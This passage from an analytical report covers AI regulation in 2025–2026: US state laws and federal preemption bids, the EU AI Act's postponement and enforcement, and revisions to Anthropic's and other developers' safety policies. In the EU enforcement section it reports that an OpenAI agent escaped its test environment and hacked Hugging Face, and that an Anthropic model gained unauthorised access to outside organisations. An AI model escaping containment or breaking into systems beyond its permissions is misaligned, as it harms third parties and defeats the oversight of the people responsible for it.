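State legislators introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, and Republicans were among the sponsors, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). Connecticut began requiring employers to disclose in layoff notices whether AI was involved. At the end of the year, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, said state regulation was still expanding, with interest from both parties (Jones, 2026, *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*).

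Illinois provides the best evidence that the threat of preemption did not deter legislators. Its bill on frontier models passed almost unanimously in 2026, with many Republican votes, six months after President Trump threatened to sue states and cut their funding. The bill resembles the California and New York laws but, unlike them, requires an independent auditor to check whether a developer follows its own safety policy. When asked about Trump's order, the sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, told the Associated Press, "I don't know if you've met Illinois, but we're pretty independent." The bill had become law by October.

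ABC News also found legislators retreating from broad AI laws to narrower ones, on subjects such as chatbots that talk to children. It attributed the retreat to governors who had vetoed or otherwise derailed broad bills such as SB 1047, not to preemption. The two causes are hard to separate. A cautious legislator would choose child safety because it is one of the subjects the White House promised to spare, but the White House made that promise because the subject is popular with voters. Bullock pointed out that states could rewrite many of the laws the White House disliked as child safety laws. If they do, the threat of preemption will have changed the subjects of bills more than the number that pass.

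### Whether companies waited

A failed attempt at preemption should make state laws look more durable, but the chance of another attempt could still be enough to make a company wait. In the earlier example of the value of waiting, the company prepares at once only if the rule is more than 83 per cent likely to apply. If a state has passed the rule and will certainly enforce it unless Congress preempts it, any chance of preemption above 17 per cent makes waiting cheaper. A company could regard the 99 to 1 vote as a heavy defeat for preemption and still see a one in five chance that Congress would preempt the state's rule within a year.

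There is some evidence that companies delayed spending on governance until the rules became clear. Anthony Habayeb, who runs the AI governance firm Monitaur, told S&P Global in March 2026 that this was the biggest mistake companies were making. His firm sells AI governance, so he has a motive to call the delay a mistake, but less of a motive to invent it. But KPMG's head of AI governance said the firm had hardly altered the framework it adopted in 2023, despite thousands of proposed rules, and advised clients to do the same. He said most large companies build their systems around international standards and do not tailor them to each state.

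Lawyers mostly advised companies to keep complying with state laws or preparing for them. Ryan Thompson of Hogan Lovells said a company that complied with a state law should continue until a court blocked it. Proskauer told employers to prepare as though Colorado's law would start on 30 June. The advice was sensible, but employers who took it spent the spring preparing for duties that never came into force. Employers who waited saved money and may well wait again next time.

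Most of these companies use AI built by others. The frontier developers had less to gain from waiting, because SB 53 has applied to them since January 2026 and preparing for it covers much of what New York will require a year later. Illinois's audit requirement was the clearest candidate for delay until the White House itself got the leading developers to agree to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026.

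### From removing rules to replacing them

Whether the prospect of preemption gives a company reason to delay preparing for a state rule depends on what would replace the rule. A company has reason to wait if Congress may suspend the rule without replacing it, as a moratorium does. If Congress will replace it with a similar rule, the company may as well start, because most of the work will be useful either way.

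Politicians have blurred the difference between removing state rules and replacing them with federal ones. Bullock observed that supporters of preemption had started calling it a "federal framework" because voters like the idea of federal AI rules much more than the idea of stopping the states from regulating. Almost all the 2025 proposals simply removed state rules, while the 2026 proposals increasingly replaced them.

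The White House sent Congress its legislative framework on 20 March 2026, asking for a "minimally burdensome national standard". EPIC called it light on protection. On 4 June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published the first detailed compromise, a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but left states free to regulate how people use them.

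In return, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish safety frameworks covering catastrophic risk, the security of unreleased model weights and the risks of internal use. The draft defined catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in property damage. It also required twice-yearly audits of the frontier developers, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

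A document from Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, and that state attorneys general could still enforce the new standards. Roll Call pointed out that the bill did not distinguish federalizing a law from preempting it. But the draft would have raised the maximum civil penalty for developers from $1 million under California's SB 53 to $1 million a day.

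Many safety groups still opposed the draft. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn today's minimum for state AI laws into a federal maximum. His group was already running ads against it in Trahan's home state. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control, but thought it gave too little protection in return for what it took from the states. Labour unions and consumer groups also objected, and House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. WLF (2026), a legal group that generally sides with business, concluded that preemption would need a bipartisan compromise even with all three branches of the federal government involved.

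Obernolte and Trahan then introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would stop states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers regarding transparency about risks, outside audits and incident reporting. It would not affect general laws, rules for companies that use AI, protections for minors or the states' own purchasing. On 19 November Trahan called for "floor preemption", which lets a state law stand if it is more protective than the federal one.

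| Proposal | Effect on state laws | Federal rules in exchange | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, May 2025 | Ten-year pause | None | Senate removed it, 99 to 1 |
| Cruz–Blackburn compromise, June 2025 | Five-year pause with exemptions | None | Collapsed before the vote |
| Defence bill, autumn 2025 | Preemption | No meaningful standard | Leaders dropped it |
| Executive Order 14365, December 2025 | Lawsuits and funding conditions | Possible disclosure standard | In force, but repeals nothing |
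| White House framework, March 2026 | Preemption of conflicting laws | A "minimally burdensome" standard | Proposal to Congress |
| Obernolte–Trahan draft, June 2026 | Three-year preemption of laws on development | Safety frameworks, audits, penalties of up to $1 million a day | House Democrats rejected it |
| FRONTIER Act with Trahan's floor, November 2026 | Stronger state laws survive | A national minimum | Before Congress |

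A federal floor would give developers less certainty than it seems to. Suppose the federal law required two audits a year and incident reports within 15 days, while a state required one audit a year and reports within 72 hours. A court might have to decide whether the state law was more protective, and until it did, a careful company would prepare to comply with both.

### Fifty regimes or no regulator

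The best argument for preemption is that a developer trains one model for the whole country. If California regulates how companies train models, its rules also affect people in Texas, who didn't elect its legislators. The two members of Congress who wrote to Commerce about the RAISE Act complained that it made New York a "de facto national regulator". Thierer's *Blue States Plot to Defeat Trump's AI Policy Vision* lists a series of articles making the same case, including "No Single State Should Dictate National AI Policy". The cost of complying with many sets of rules also falls hardest on start-ups, which can't afford to hire firms like KPMG.

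This argument supports something like the division in the June draft, with federal rules for building models and state rules for using them, but not a moratorium on state laws without federal rules to replace them. Frontier developers do not yet face the fifty discordant regimes described in Trump's order. Three states had frontier laws by October 2026, and all three rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Differing state laws are a more serious problem for a company that uses AI to hire people or set prices in 30 states.

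Opponents of preemption reply that only the states have passed AI safety laws, while Congress has debated the subject for years without passing one. They argue that if Congress blocked state laws first and promised federal rules later, developers would already have what they wanted and would have little reason to help pass those rules. Models are also improving so fast that even a good federal law could be outdated in three years, and the states could not fill the gaps.

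The Center for American Progress (2025), a left-leaning think tank, suggested the Clean Air Act as a model because it sets national standards and lets states adopt stronger ones. But the Act gives states less freedom over new cars, which, like AI models, are sold nationwide. It generally forbids states to set their own emission standards for new cars, though California can get an exemption and other states can copy California's rules. A similar arrangement for AI would give developers two sets of rules to follow instead of fifty, but it would also give California the national influence that supporters of preemption dislike.

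Carson's complaint about a federal ceiling is strongest against the 2025 proposals. The June draft's ceiling was stricter on audits and penalties than SB 53, California's current law, so it would have constrained developers more for three years. A safety advocate could still reasonably refuse the trade, because SB 53 already exists and the Senate might have removed the draft's audits.

### After the midterms

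Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expected the patchwork of state laws to continue but thought the result could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. Hashim had warned the day after the vote that any strong bill would still need Trump's signature. Trump wants a minimal federal standard that overrides state laws, while Trahan wants a national minimum that states can exceed. A bill that satisfies both is hard to imagine unless events frighten one side into changing its position.

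Smith linked the election to a $2.5 trillion fall in technology shares over the following days. That figure is not the market's estimate of what AI safety laws would cost, because investors were also worried about how companies would finance their AI spending and about Democrats slowing data centre construction, which matters far more to a chip maker's profits than an audit does.

For developers, the election mostly changed what a federal preemption law is likely to contain. In May 2025, a company that expected Congress to act could hope to shed its state obligations without taking on federal ones. By December 2026, the Democratic sponsor of the leading House bill wanted to rewrite it so that stronger state rules would survive. A company that puts off the audits Illinois requires in the hope of federal relief may therefore find that Congress requires audits too.

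## The postponement of parts of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act was a stronger commitment than an executive order by Schelling's standard, because it was a statute. But the EU postponed some of the Act's starting dates, and did so less than a month before the main one.

### What moved and what stayed

The original dates below come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* as it stood before the change. The new dates come from the regulation that the European Parliament and Council adopted in July 2026.

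| Duties | Original start | Amended start |
|---|---|---|
| Eight banned practices, such as social scoring | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| New general-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Fines and other enforcement against developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Telling people that they are talking to a chatbot or seeing a deepfake | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
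| Machine-readable marks in AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 for systems already on sale, otherwise unchanged |
| High-risk systems in listed uses | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems built into regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

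The postponement gave suppliers and users sixteen more months to comply for the listed uses, such as sorting job applications, scoring exams and deciding who gets a loan. It gave them twelve more months for the regulated products, such as surgical robots.

For some products the delay will last much longer. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin stays exempt until its supplier significantly changes the design. The European Parliament and Council clarified that selling a single unit before the deadline exempts every later unit of the same model. A company that first sells a CV-sorting tool in November 2027 can therefore keep selling it without complying, whereas under the old calendar it would have had to comply from the start. Many suppliers will lose the exemption quickly because most software is updated often, but suppliers now have a reason to launch before the deadline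 and delay improvements after it. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

The amendment also permanently softened some duties. Companies must now take measures to help their staff learn about AI, but no longer have to ensure that staff understand it. The amendment also removed machinery from the Act's main regime for high-risk products, and machinery law is due to include similar requirements by August 2028.

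The amendment gave frontier developers little extra time and strengthened their supervisor. Of their own deadlines, the only one it postponed by much was the one for marking content, which moved by four months. It gave more power to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. When a company builds a product on its own model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, the office is now solely responsible for supervising that product too, with some exceptions. Its officials can inspect the company's premises in the EU, seal its records and impose daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover. For a company with $20 billion in annual sales, the maximum would be about $2.7 million a day.

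The delay therefore gives frontier developers only indirect evidence about their own rules.

### From refusal to postponement

The Commission had already announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw its 2022 proposal for a directive on AI liability, because it saw no prospect of agreement. The directive would have made it easier for people harmed by an AI system to get evidence from the company and prove in court what had caused the harm. Its withdrawal removed only part of the threat of lawsuits, because a separate directive extends product liability to software sold after 9 December 2026.

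On 3 July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, the chip equipment maker ASML and the AI developer Mistral, asked the Commission to "stop the clock" on the AI Act for two years. They wanted the pause to cover the rules on high-risk systems and also the rules on general-purpose models, which were due to start applying a month later. The next day a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told reporters, "There is no grace period. There is no pause."

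On 19 November 2025, four and a half months after committing to the AI Act's timetable, the Commission proposed a pause for high-risk systems. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes the package of changes to digital law that included this proposal. The Commission had kept the half of its commitment that covered general-purpose models, since the duties for those models started on 2 August as planned.

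Regnier may have been sincere, or may only have been describing the law as it stood. But the European standards bodies had already missed their April 2025 deadline for the technical standards that suppliers of high-risk systems needed, so there were visible signs of trouble when he spoke. A regulator that expects to postpone a rule also has a good reason to deny it, because many companies would stop preparing as soon as they knew. Companies should therefore have given the denial little weight, and could have learned more by asking about the standards committees' progress.

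The postponement looks like time inconsistency, but it differs in one way from Kydland and Prescott's flood plain example, in which the public failed to prepare and the government gave way. Here public bodies were behind too. The European Parliament and Council blamed both the late standards and member states that had been slow to set up their authorities. According to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), only eight of the 27 member states had notified the Commission by March 2026 of the contact points they were supposed to set up by August 2025. A supplier could not have prevented these delays by doing all its own work on time.

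For the eight months between the proposal and the final law, companies faced a legal deadline of August 2026 that most observers expected to be delayed. Parliament settled its amendments on 26 March. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reported that a deal expected in late April slipped because negotiators disagreed about regulated products. Parliament approved the agreed text on 16 June, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The new dates appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July, nine days before the old deadline.

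A supplier that needed six months to prepare had to decide by the start of February whether to begin, before Parliament had taken a position. If it waited and the talks failed, it would have been breaking the law in August. Waiting turned out to be cheaper, and the companies that prepared for the original deadline paid for work they could have put off.

### Whether enforcing without standards would have been worse

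The Act sets broad requirements for high-risk systems, such as that they be suitably accurate and that people be able to oversee them. Standards turn these requirements into tests and procedures, and the law presumes that a supplier who follows an approved standard has complied. Without standards, each supplier has to decide what "suitably" means and defend its answer later. The legislators argued that keeping the original date would "risk a significant increase in implementation costs".

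This defence is strongest for products that an accredited body has to approve before sale, including some biometric systems. If no body is accredited, no supplier can lawfully sell these products. The defence is weaker for hiring, credit and most of the other listed uses, where suppliers assess their own systems. Without the postponement, those suppliers would have faced legal doubt and some wasted effort, but no ban on sales.

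The EU could have taken the milder step of delaying only the fines, as it had already done for general-purpose models in the same Act. Duties for those models started in August 2025, but the Commission could not fine their developers until August 2026. The Commission could have proposed a similar year without fines for hiring and credit systems, which would have kept the duties in place and preserved some of the pressure to prepare.

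Experience with general-purpose models suggests that this would have worked only partly. Developers have to publish a summary of their training data, but by August 2026 many had published only sketchy information or none, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Some of them may not have been in breach, since models already on the market in August 2025 have until 2027 to comply, as Stieffatre explained in *AI Act obligations officially enter into force in EU*. Even so, a legal duty without penalties didn't persuade every developer to publish, and a year without fines might have done even less to persuade the far larger number of firms that sell or use high-risk systems to comply.

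The lack of standards is therefore a fair reason to delay at least part of the Act, but it doesn't excuse the Commission's flat refusal to delay in July 2025. The Commission could have said then that the date depended on the standards, as it proposed in November. Under that proposal, the duties would have begun a set time after the Commission confirmed that standards or other support were ready, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest possible dates. If the Commission had said this in July, companies would have known to follow the progress of the standards, and it would not have had to break a promise.

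The companies that will have to follow the standards employ many of the experts who write them, so if the dates had depended on when the standards were ready, those companies could have postponed their own duties by working slowly. Parliament and the Council removed this incentive by fixing the dates at the latest ones the conditional scheme allowed.

But the reliability of a fixed date depends on the preparations for it. Under the regulation, the Commission "should ensure" that support is ready in good time, to avoid further delays, but the regulation has no provision for what happens if the standards are late again. Suppliers have already seen late standards lead to a postponement. In the autumn of 2027, it would be sensible for them to judge whether the December date will hold more by the state of the standards than by what a spokesman says.

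### What firms did with the extra time

There is very little public evidence on how many firms paused compliance work after November 2025 or after the amendment passed, and most of it is advice to firms. National Law Review published a warning on 31 July 2026 against seeing the amendment as a broad pause on AI regulation, and White & Case told businesses to update their compliance plans. A firm could follow this advice and still move its engineers to other work for a year.

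The broken promise gave suppliers of high-risk systems some reason to suspect that their duties would never start, and suppliers who believed this would stop preparing. Early effort also benefited them less than the EU had led them to expect. Mishcon's *Article 113* reproduces a passage of the original Act that encouraged suppliers to start complying voluntarily before they had to. Those who did so before the standards existed may have to redo some of the work.

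The evidence is slightly better for a duty that mostly took effect on schedule. In August 2026, the month the duty began, 高 reported that more than 180 organisations, including OpenAI, were on the first list of signatories to a separate voluntary code on labelling AI-generated content. OpenAI said that it used two methods of marking content and had extended them to audio. This fits the idea that firms prepare when a deadline looks firm. But signing a code takes little effort, and labelling a picture is a much smaller job than redesigning a hiring system, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference the postponement caused.

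### Too little change or too much

Some critics wanted the EU to go much further. The legal scholar Raposo (2026) argued in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act overregulates and that its requirements for high-risk systems are excessive. She called the changes "more cosmetic than real" and thought the EU had only gained time. If she is right, suppliers will face the same excessive duties in December 2027 and will lobby against them again. A company that agrees with her has a reason to delay compliance, since a second amendment might remove the duties it would be paying to meet.

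Others saw the postponement as a surrender to industry. In November 2025 more than a hundred civil society groups and trade unions attacked the Commission's digital package, which also touched privacy law, as the biggest rollback of digital rights in the EU's history. The sequence of events partly supports this view. Companies asked for a two-year delay in July 2025, and a year later they had 16 months for listed uses and 12 months for regulated products, but no delay for general-purpose models.

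Late standards explain the new dates better than lobbying does, because the Commission initially tied the delay to the standards and left alone the duties that did not depend on them. But they don't explain the rest of the amendment, which weakens the duty on staff training, simplifies the registration of some systems and gives medium-sized companies extra concessions. The arguments for and against these changes would have been just as strong if every standard had arrived on time. The legislators defended the changes as relief from unnecessary burdens. A company would reasonably conclude that the EU will reopen a finished AI law when enough firms complain about its cost.

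The amendment that postponed parts of the Act also banned AI "nudify" apps, so the EU does not only loosen its rules under pressure. A year after the November protest, the argument had moved to enforcement, and civil society groups were urging EU leaders to back it in full, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

The EU was also late with the rules for frontier developers, but it kept the date on which their duties began. The Act called for a code of practice by 2 May 2025, explaining how developers of general-purpose models could meet their duties. The Commission published the code on 10 July, 23 days before those duties took effect.

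The code is voluntary and has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The third applies only to models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers of such models have to assess and reduce severe risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. Developers that sign the code get a simpler way to show that they comply. According to Stieffatre, signatories were also to have time to implement the code.

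About two dozen companies had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI by the start of August 2025, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Mistral had asked for a two-year pause only weeks before, but a company can lobby for a delay and still prepare in case it doesn't get one.

Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and criticised the copyright provisions as overreach.

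Neither decision released the company from the Act itself. A developer that doesn't sign has to meet the same duties in another way and persuade the AI Office that it has. Meta's refusal is therefore poor evidence that it thought the EU was bluffing. A company that expected strict enforcement might also refuse, if it believed signing would commit it to more than the law required. But refusing was less risky in 2025 than it would be now, because the Commission could not start fining anyone for another year.

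xAI's choice is easier to interpret. It objected to the rules that might limit what it could train on, and accepted those that asked it to manage severe risks, as other leading developers already said they did. This suggests that the safety duties were not the part of the Act that cost it most.

All these decisions came before the Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, so they can't show how the delay changed expectations. The original Act let the Commission give the code general validity throughout the EU, but the European Parliament and Council removed that power in the amendment on the ground that such codes have limited legal effect. The EU can therefore no longer use that power to make Meta follow the code it rejected.

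### What the AI Office has done with its powers

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, test the models, order changes and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with $20 billion in annual turnover could be fined $600 million, six hundred times the maximum under California's SB 53. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began.

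The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers in the EU, had found the office very cooperative until then. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, he thought the requests showed that the office had changed its approach and now expected developers to have their documents ready and to have either signed the code or met the requirements of its three chapters in another way.

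Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that some of the most advanced developers had received questions about security. The Commission asked how they stopped people or AI systems from stealing their models, how much access they gave outside evaluators, and how they monitored a model after release. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright, because they had not published the summary of their training data or had ignored earlier informal requests. If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request and then impose a fine.

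During the summer, an OpenAI agent escaped from its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. 高 reported that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company's blog post.

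On 11 September Regnier, the Commission spokesman who had ruled out a pause fourteen months earlier, said that the Act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could, in extreme cases, "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). "Fully enforced" was an exaggeration, since the EU had postponed the high-risk duties only that summer. But developers had better reason to believe him this time, because the office had already started asking questions.

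Virkkunen disclosed in October that the EU AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. The office sent them after finding that the documents the two companies had volunteered were not enough, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which drew on a Euronews report. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that in early December the Commission was still assessing the replies and could open formal investigations before the end of the month.

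The US Commerce Department moved much faster in June, when Anthropic took two models offline within days of releasing them. The European procedure is slow, but a developer can read the steps in advance, answer questions and offer commitments before it has to pay a fine. A developer deciding where to spend on safeguards can plan for this procedure far more easily than for an unexplained order, even though the possible fine is very large.

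The biggest doubt is whether the Act covers what happened. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers contest the Act's reach, and *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) cites legal experts who ask how far the Commission's powers extend when a model escapes from a test. The doubt probably arises partly because the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, though not testing in real-world conditions. The companies can argue that these were internal tests, and the Commission can reply that a test stops being internal once the model has broken into somebody else's computers.

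If the Commission wins that argument, developers will have to treat accidents during testing as a legal risk in Europe, with fines based on their worldwide sales. If it loses, they will learn that a rule can take effect on schedule, with a strong regulator to enforce it, and still not cover the conduct that most alarmed the public.

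## What developers changed in their own safety policies

Anthropic made the biggest change to a frontier developer's safety framework since the reversals began when it published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February 2026. The new version dropped what many people had understood as a promise to stop training or releasing models that the company could not make safe enough.

### What Anthropic had promised

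Anthropic published the first version of the policy in September 2023 and built it on if-then commitments. If a model could seriously help someone make a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic had to have stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. If the safeguards weren't ready in time, it would pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last version before the change, still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards.

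Anthropic thought that some safeguards needed at the later stages, such as stopping hostile states from misusing its models, would probably be beyond any single company. Anthropic (2026) recalled hoping that governments would clearly see the dangers by the time models were capable enough to need these safeguards, and would help put them in place. It had also planned to use its own test results to persuade governments and other developers to act.

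Anthropic acted early partly because it hoped for a rule, unlike the companies in most economic models of regulatory threats, which act early because they fear one.

One of Anthropic's three reasons for the change was that its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous. More powerful models were also available by the time such studies ended. This left the company with a weak case for asking others to act.

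Anthropic also blamed "an anti-regulatory political climate", in which governments had moved slowly on safety and put competitiveness and growth first. Its remaining reason was that one company could not meet the most demanding requirements alone. It cited a report by RAND, a research institute, which found that security strong enough to stop the most capable states from stealing a model was "currently not possible".

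### What it dropped, kept and added

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, compares Anthropic's old and new safety policies. They found that Anthropic had removed the language implying a pause and no longer specified safeguards two levels ahead of its current models. Anthropic also turned its commitment to security against theft by states into a recommendation for the whole industry. It dropped nuclear and radiological risks from the policy, along with references to cyber operations. Dropping the cyber references looks unfortunate in hindsight, because a few months later models from several developers, including Anthropic, broke into outside computer systems.

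Anthropic did not weaken any existing safeguard. It kept its protections against chemical and biological weapons, an officer responsible for the policy, an anonymous channel for staff to report violations, and a yearly outside check on whether it follows its procedures.

Anthropic's safety policy now requires the company to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The report assesses the overall danger from its models, including some that only its staff use. Anthropic must also keep a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that it describes as ambitious but not binding. If a competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at a similar cost, Anthropic must make a significant effort to match it.

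Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still includes some promises to delay. The company will hold back an extremely capable model until it can make a strong case that the model is safe, if no competitor is close to building one. It will also delay if all its competitors at that level have strong safeguards that it has not matched. In both situations, a delay would not hand the lead to a less careful developer.

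Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first, mainly because they thought it made the release of dangerous models more likely. They came to see it more favourably because they had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they thought it better for a company to admit its limits than to maintain a promise it would break. But they worried that other developers would copy the weaker commitments but not the new reports.

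Anthropic has kept up the reporting so far. It published its *Risk Report* (2026) in August, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met a goal for testing its safeguards almost three months early. In April, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose its directors, the power to request outside reviews of the reports. But the company has kept changing the policy itself. It lists four further versions by 8 July, and the August report describes new thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons.

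### Whether weaker regulation caused the change

Anthropic's explanation suggests that it did, at least in part. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, who had written about such policies before, went further, arguing that the value of such policies had always depended on whether they became regulation, that this was now "extremely unlikely", and that Anthropic was relying on transparency instead.

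Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, disagreed about the cause. Williams and Freund quote him as saying that "sufficient regulation isn't looking likely". He does believe that, but he said it while explaining what had *not* prompted the revision. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he wrote that the poor prospects for regulation were not new and that the change was mainly meant to fix design flaws. He had pushed for it since February 2025, a year before it happened.

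Karnofsky worried most about a bad incentive. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed the next threshold, it would have to pause or slow down on its own, which would badly hurt the company and bring little public benefit. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the models were not so capable or that the safeguards were nearly good enough. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements, but he did not want it to keep working under that pressure. He also thought that staff worked better towards difficult but achievable goals than towards security standards that nobody knew how to meet.

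Karnofsky has an interest in presenting the change as an improvement, but he did not blame politicians for it, even though that would have been an easy excuse. The Pentagon accused Anthropic of endangering national security in the same month that version 3.0 came out. By his account, Karnofsky had begun arguing for the change long before that, which counts against explaining it as a response to the accusation.

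Still, the flaw he described was partly a result of weak regulation. Suppose a pause would cost Anthropic $600 million if its competitors carried on, but only $100 million if a law made them pause too. If such a law has an even chance of passing, the pause costs $350 million on average. If the chance falls to 10 per cent, the average cost rises to $550 million, and the company has more reason to find that no pause is needed. A reversal can therefore weaken a company's voluntary promise even if the company wanted the rule.

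The measurement problem also depends on politics. Ambiguous tests would matter less if the law treated a model as dangerous until its developer proved otherwise. Karnofsky admitted he had overestimated policymakers' appetite for that approach. With strong political will to slow AI down, he wrote, "the situation might be different". Most plausibly, low expectations of regulation made the old promise much harder to keep but did not trigger the 2026 rewrite.

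Competition had shaped the policy from the beginning. A footnote in the 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival heading for catastrophe. In October 2024, Anthropic widened this exception to cover any competitor that was about to pass one of its thresholds without equivalent safeguards. In that case, Anthropic would also have pressed the US government to regulate. The pause was therefore conditional before Trump won the election, although many people outside the company did not realise it. Another LessWrong commenter recalled more than a dozen occasions when Anthropic employees had described the policy as binding.

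Anthropic also did not blame any of the four reversals by name. It complained that safety had gained little traction "at the federal level", but praised California, New York and the EU for requiring developers to publish safety frameworks. The veto of SB 1047 is therefore an unlikely cause of Anthropic's change, since California had a replacement in force by then. The EU's postponement is also unlikely, because it was still only a proposal and would not have changed the duties of general-purpose model developers. The revocation of Executive Order 14110 and the campaign against state laws fit the complaint better. But Congress had not passed an AI safety law under Biden either, so Anthropic might have been just as disappointed if Trump had kept the order.

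California's SB 53 did not stop Anthropic from changing its voluntary safety policy, since the law lets developers decide most of what their frameworks contain. Anthropic meets its legal duties through a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, so it could rewrite the voluntary policy without changing that one. A disclosure law of this kind makes it harder for a company to have no policy, but does little to stop it from dropping a particular commitment.

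Some critics thought Anthropic was treating the political climate as something it could not influence. One wrote on LessWrong that frontier developers had a responsibility to build support for a pause by telling the public it was possible and desirable. Williams and Freund argued more mildly that if the problem is that no company can act alone, Anthropic should push harder for rules that bind everyone.

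### The Seoul commitments and other developers

Other developers' frameworks did not simply get weaker after the reversals. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the limits they had set. Four more companies joined later.

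Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks when they signed. Two smaller companies, the American start-up Magic and South Korea's Naver, published theirs in the summer of 2024. Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia followed around the time of the Paris summit, and xAI published a draft.

Companies published many of these frameworks within weeks of the revocation of Executive Order 14110. If fear of federal regulation had been their main reason for publishing, some might have dropped the idea at that point. A promise to foreign governments, with a public deadline, seems to have been enough to get them to publish. But the frameworks also took little effort to write, and companies could decide how strict to make them.

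The number of companies with frameworks then stopped growing. Williams and Freund still counted 12 in early 2026, so at least eight of the 20 signatories had none a year after the deadline. Pressure may have weakened. The companies without frameworks may also have had less to put in one, since most were not training the most capable models.

Leading developers made their safety promises more dependent on one another. In February 2025, Google DeepMind revised its Frontier Safety Framework to present some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, and warned that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others did the same. Anthropic made much the same change a year later and drew far more criticism, probably because people had taken its original promise more literally.

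OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, reserving the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Before doing so, it would have to confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI itself would decide whether it had met these conditions.

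Meta's first framework, also from February 2025, was stricter on paper. Meta said it would stop developing a model that posed a "critical" risk the company could not reduce, and would not release one that posed a "high" risk.

Google and OpenAI added their conditions as federal officials were losing interest in regulating AI, which fits the idea that companies loosen voluntary promises when regulatory threats weaken. But competition was also growing. On 20 January 2025, the day Trump revoked the order, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that rivalled some of the best American ones. The new conditions concern what rivals do, and R1 was a good reason to worry about rivals that no American law could bind.

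### Changes and reversals in order

| Date | Change in safety policy or practice | Nearest reversal | Does the timing support a link? |
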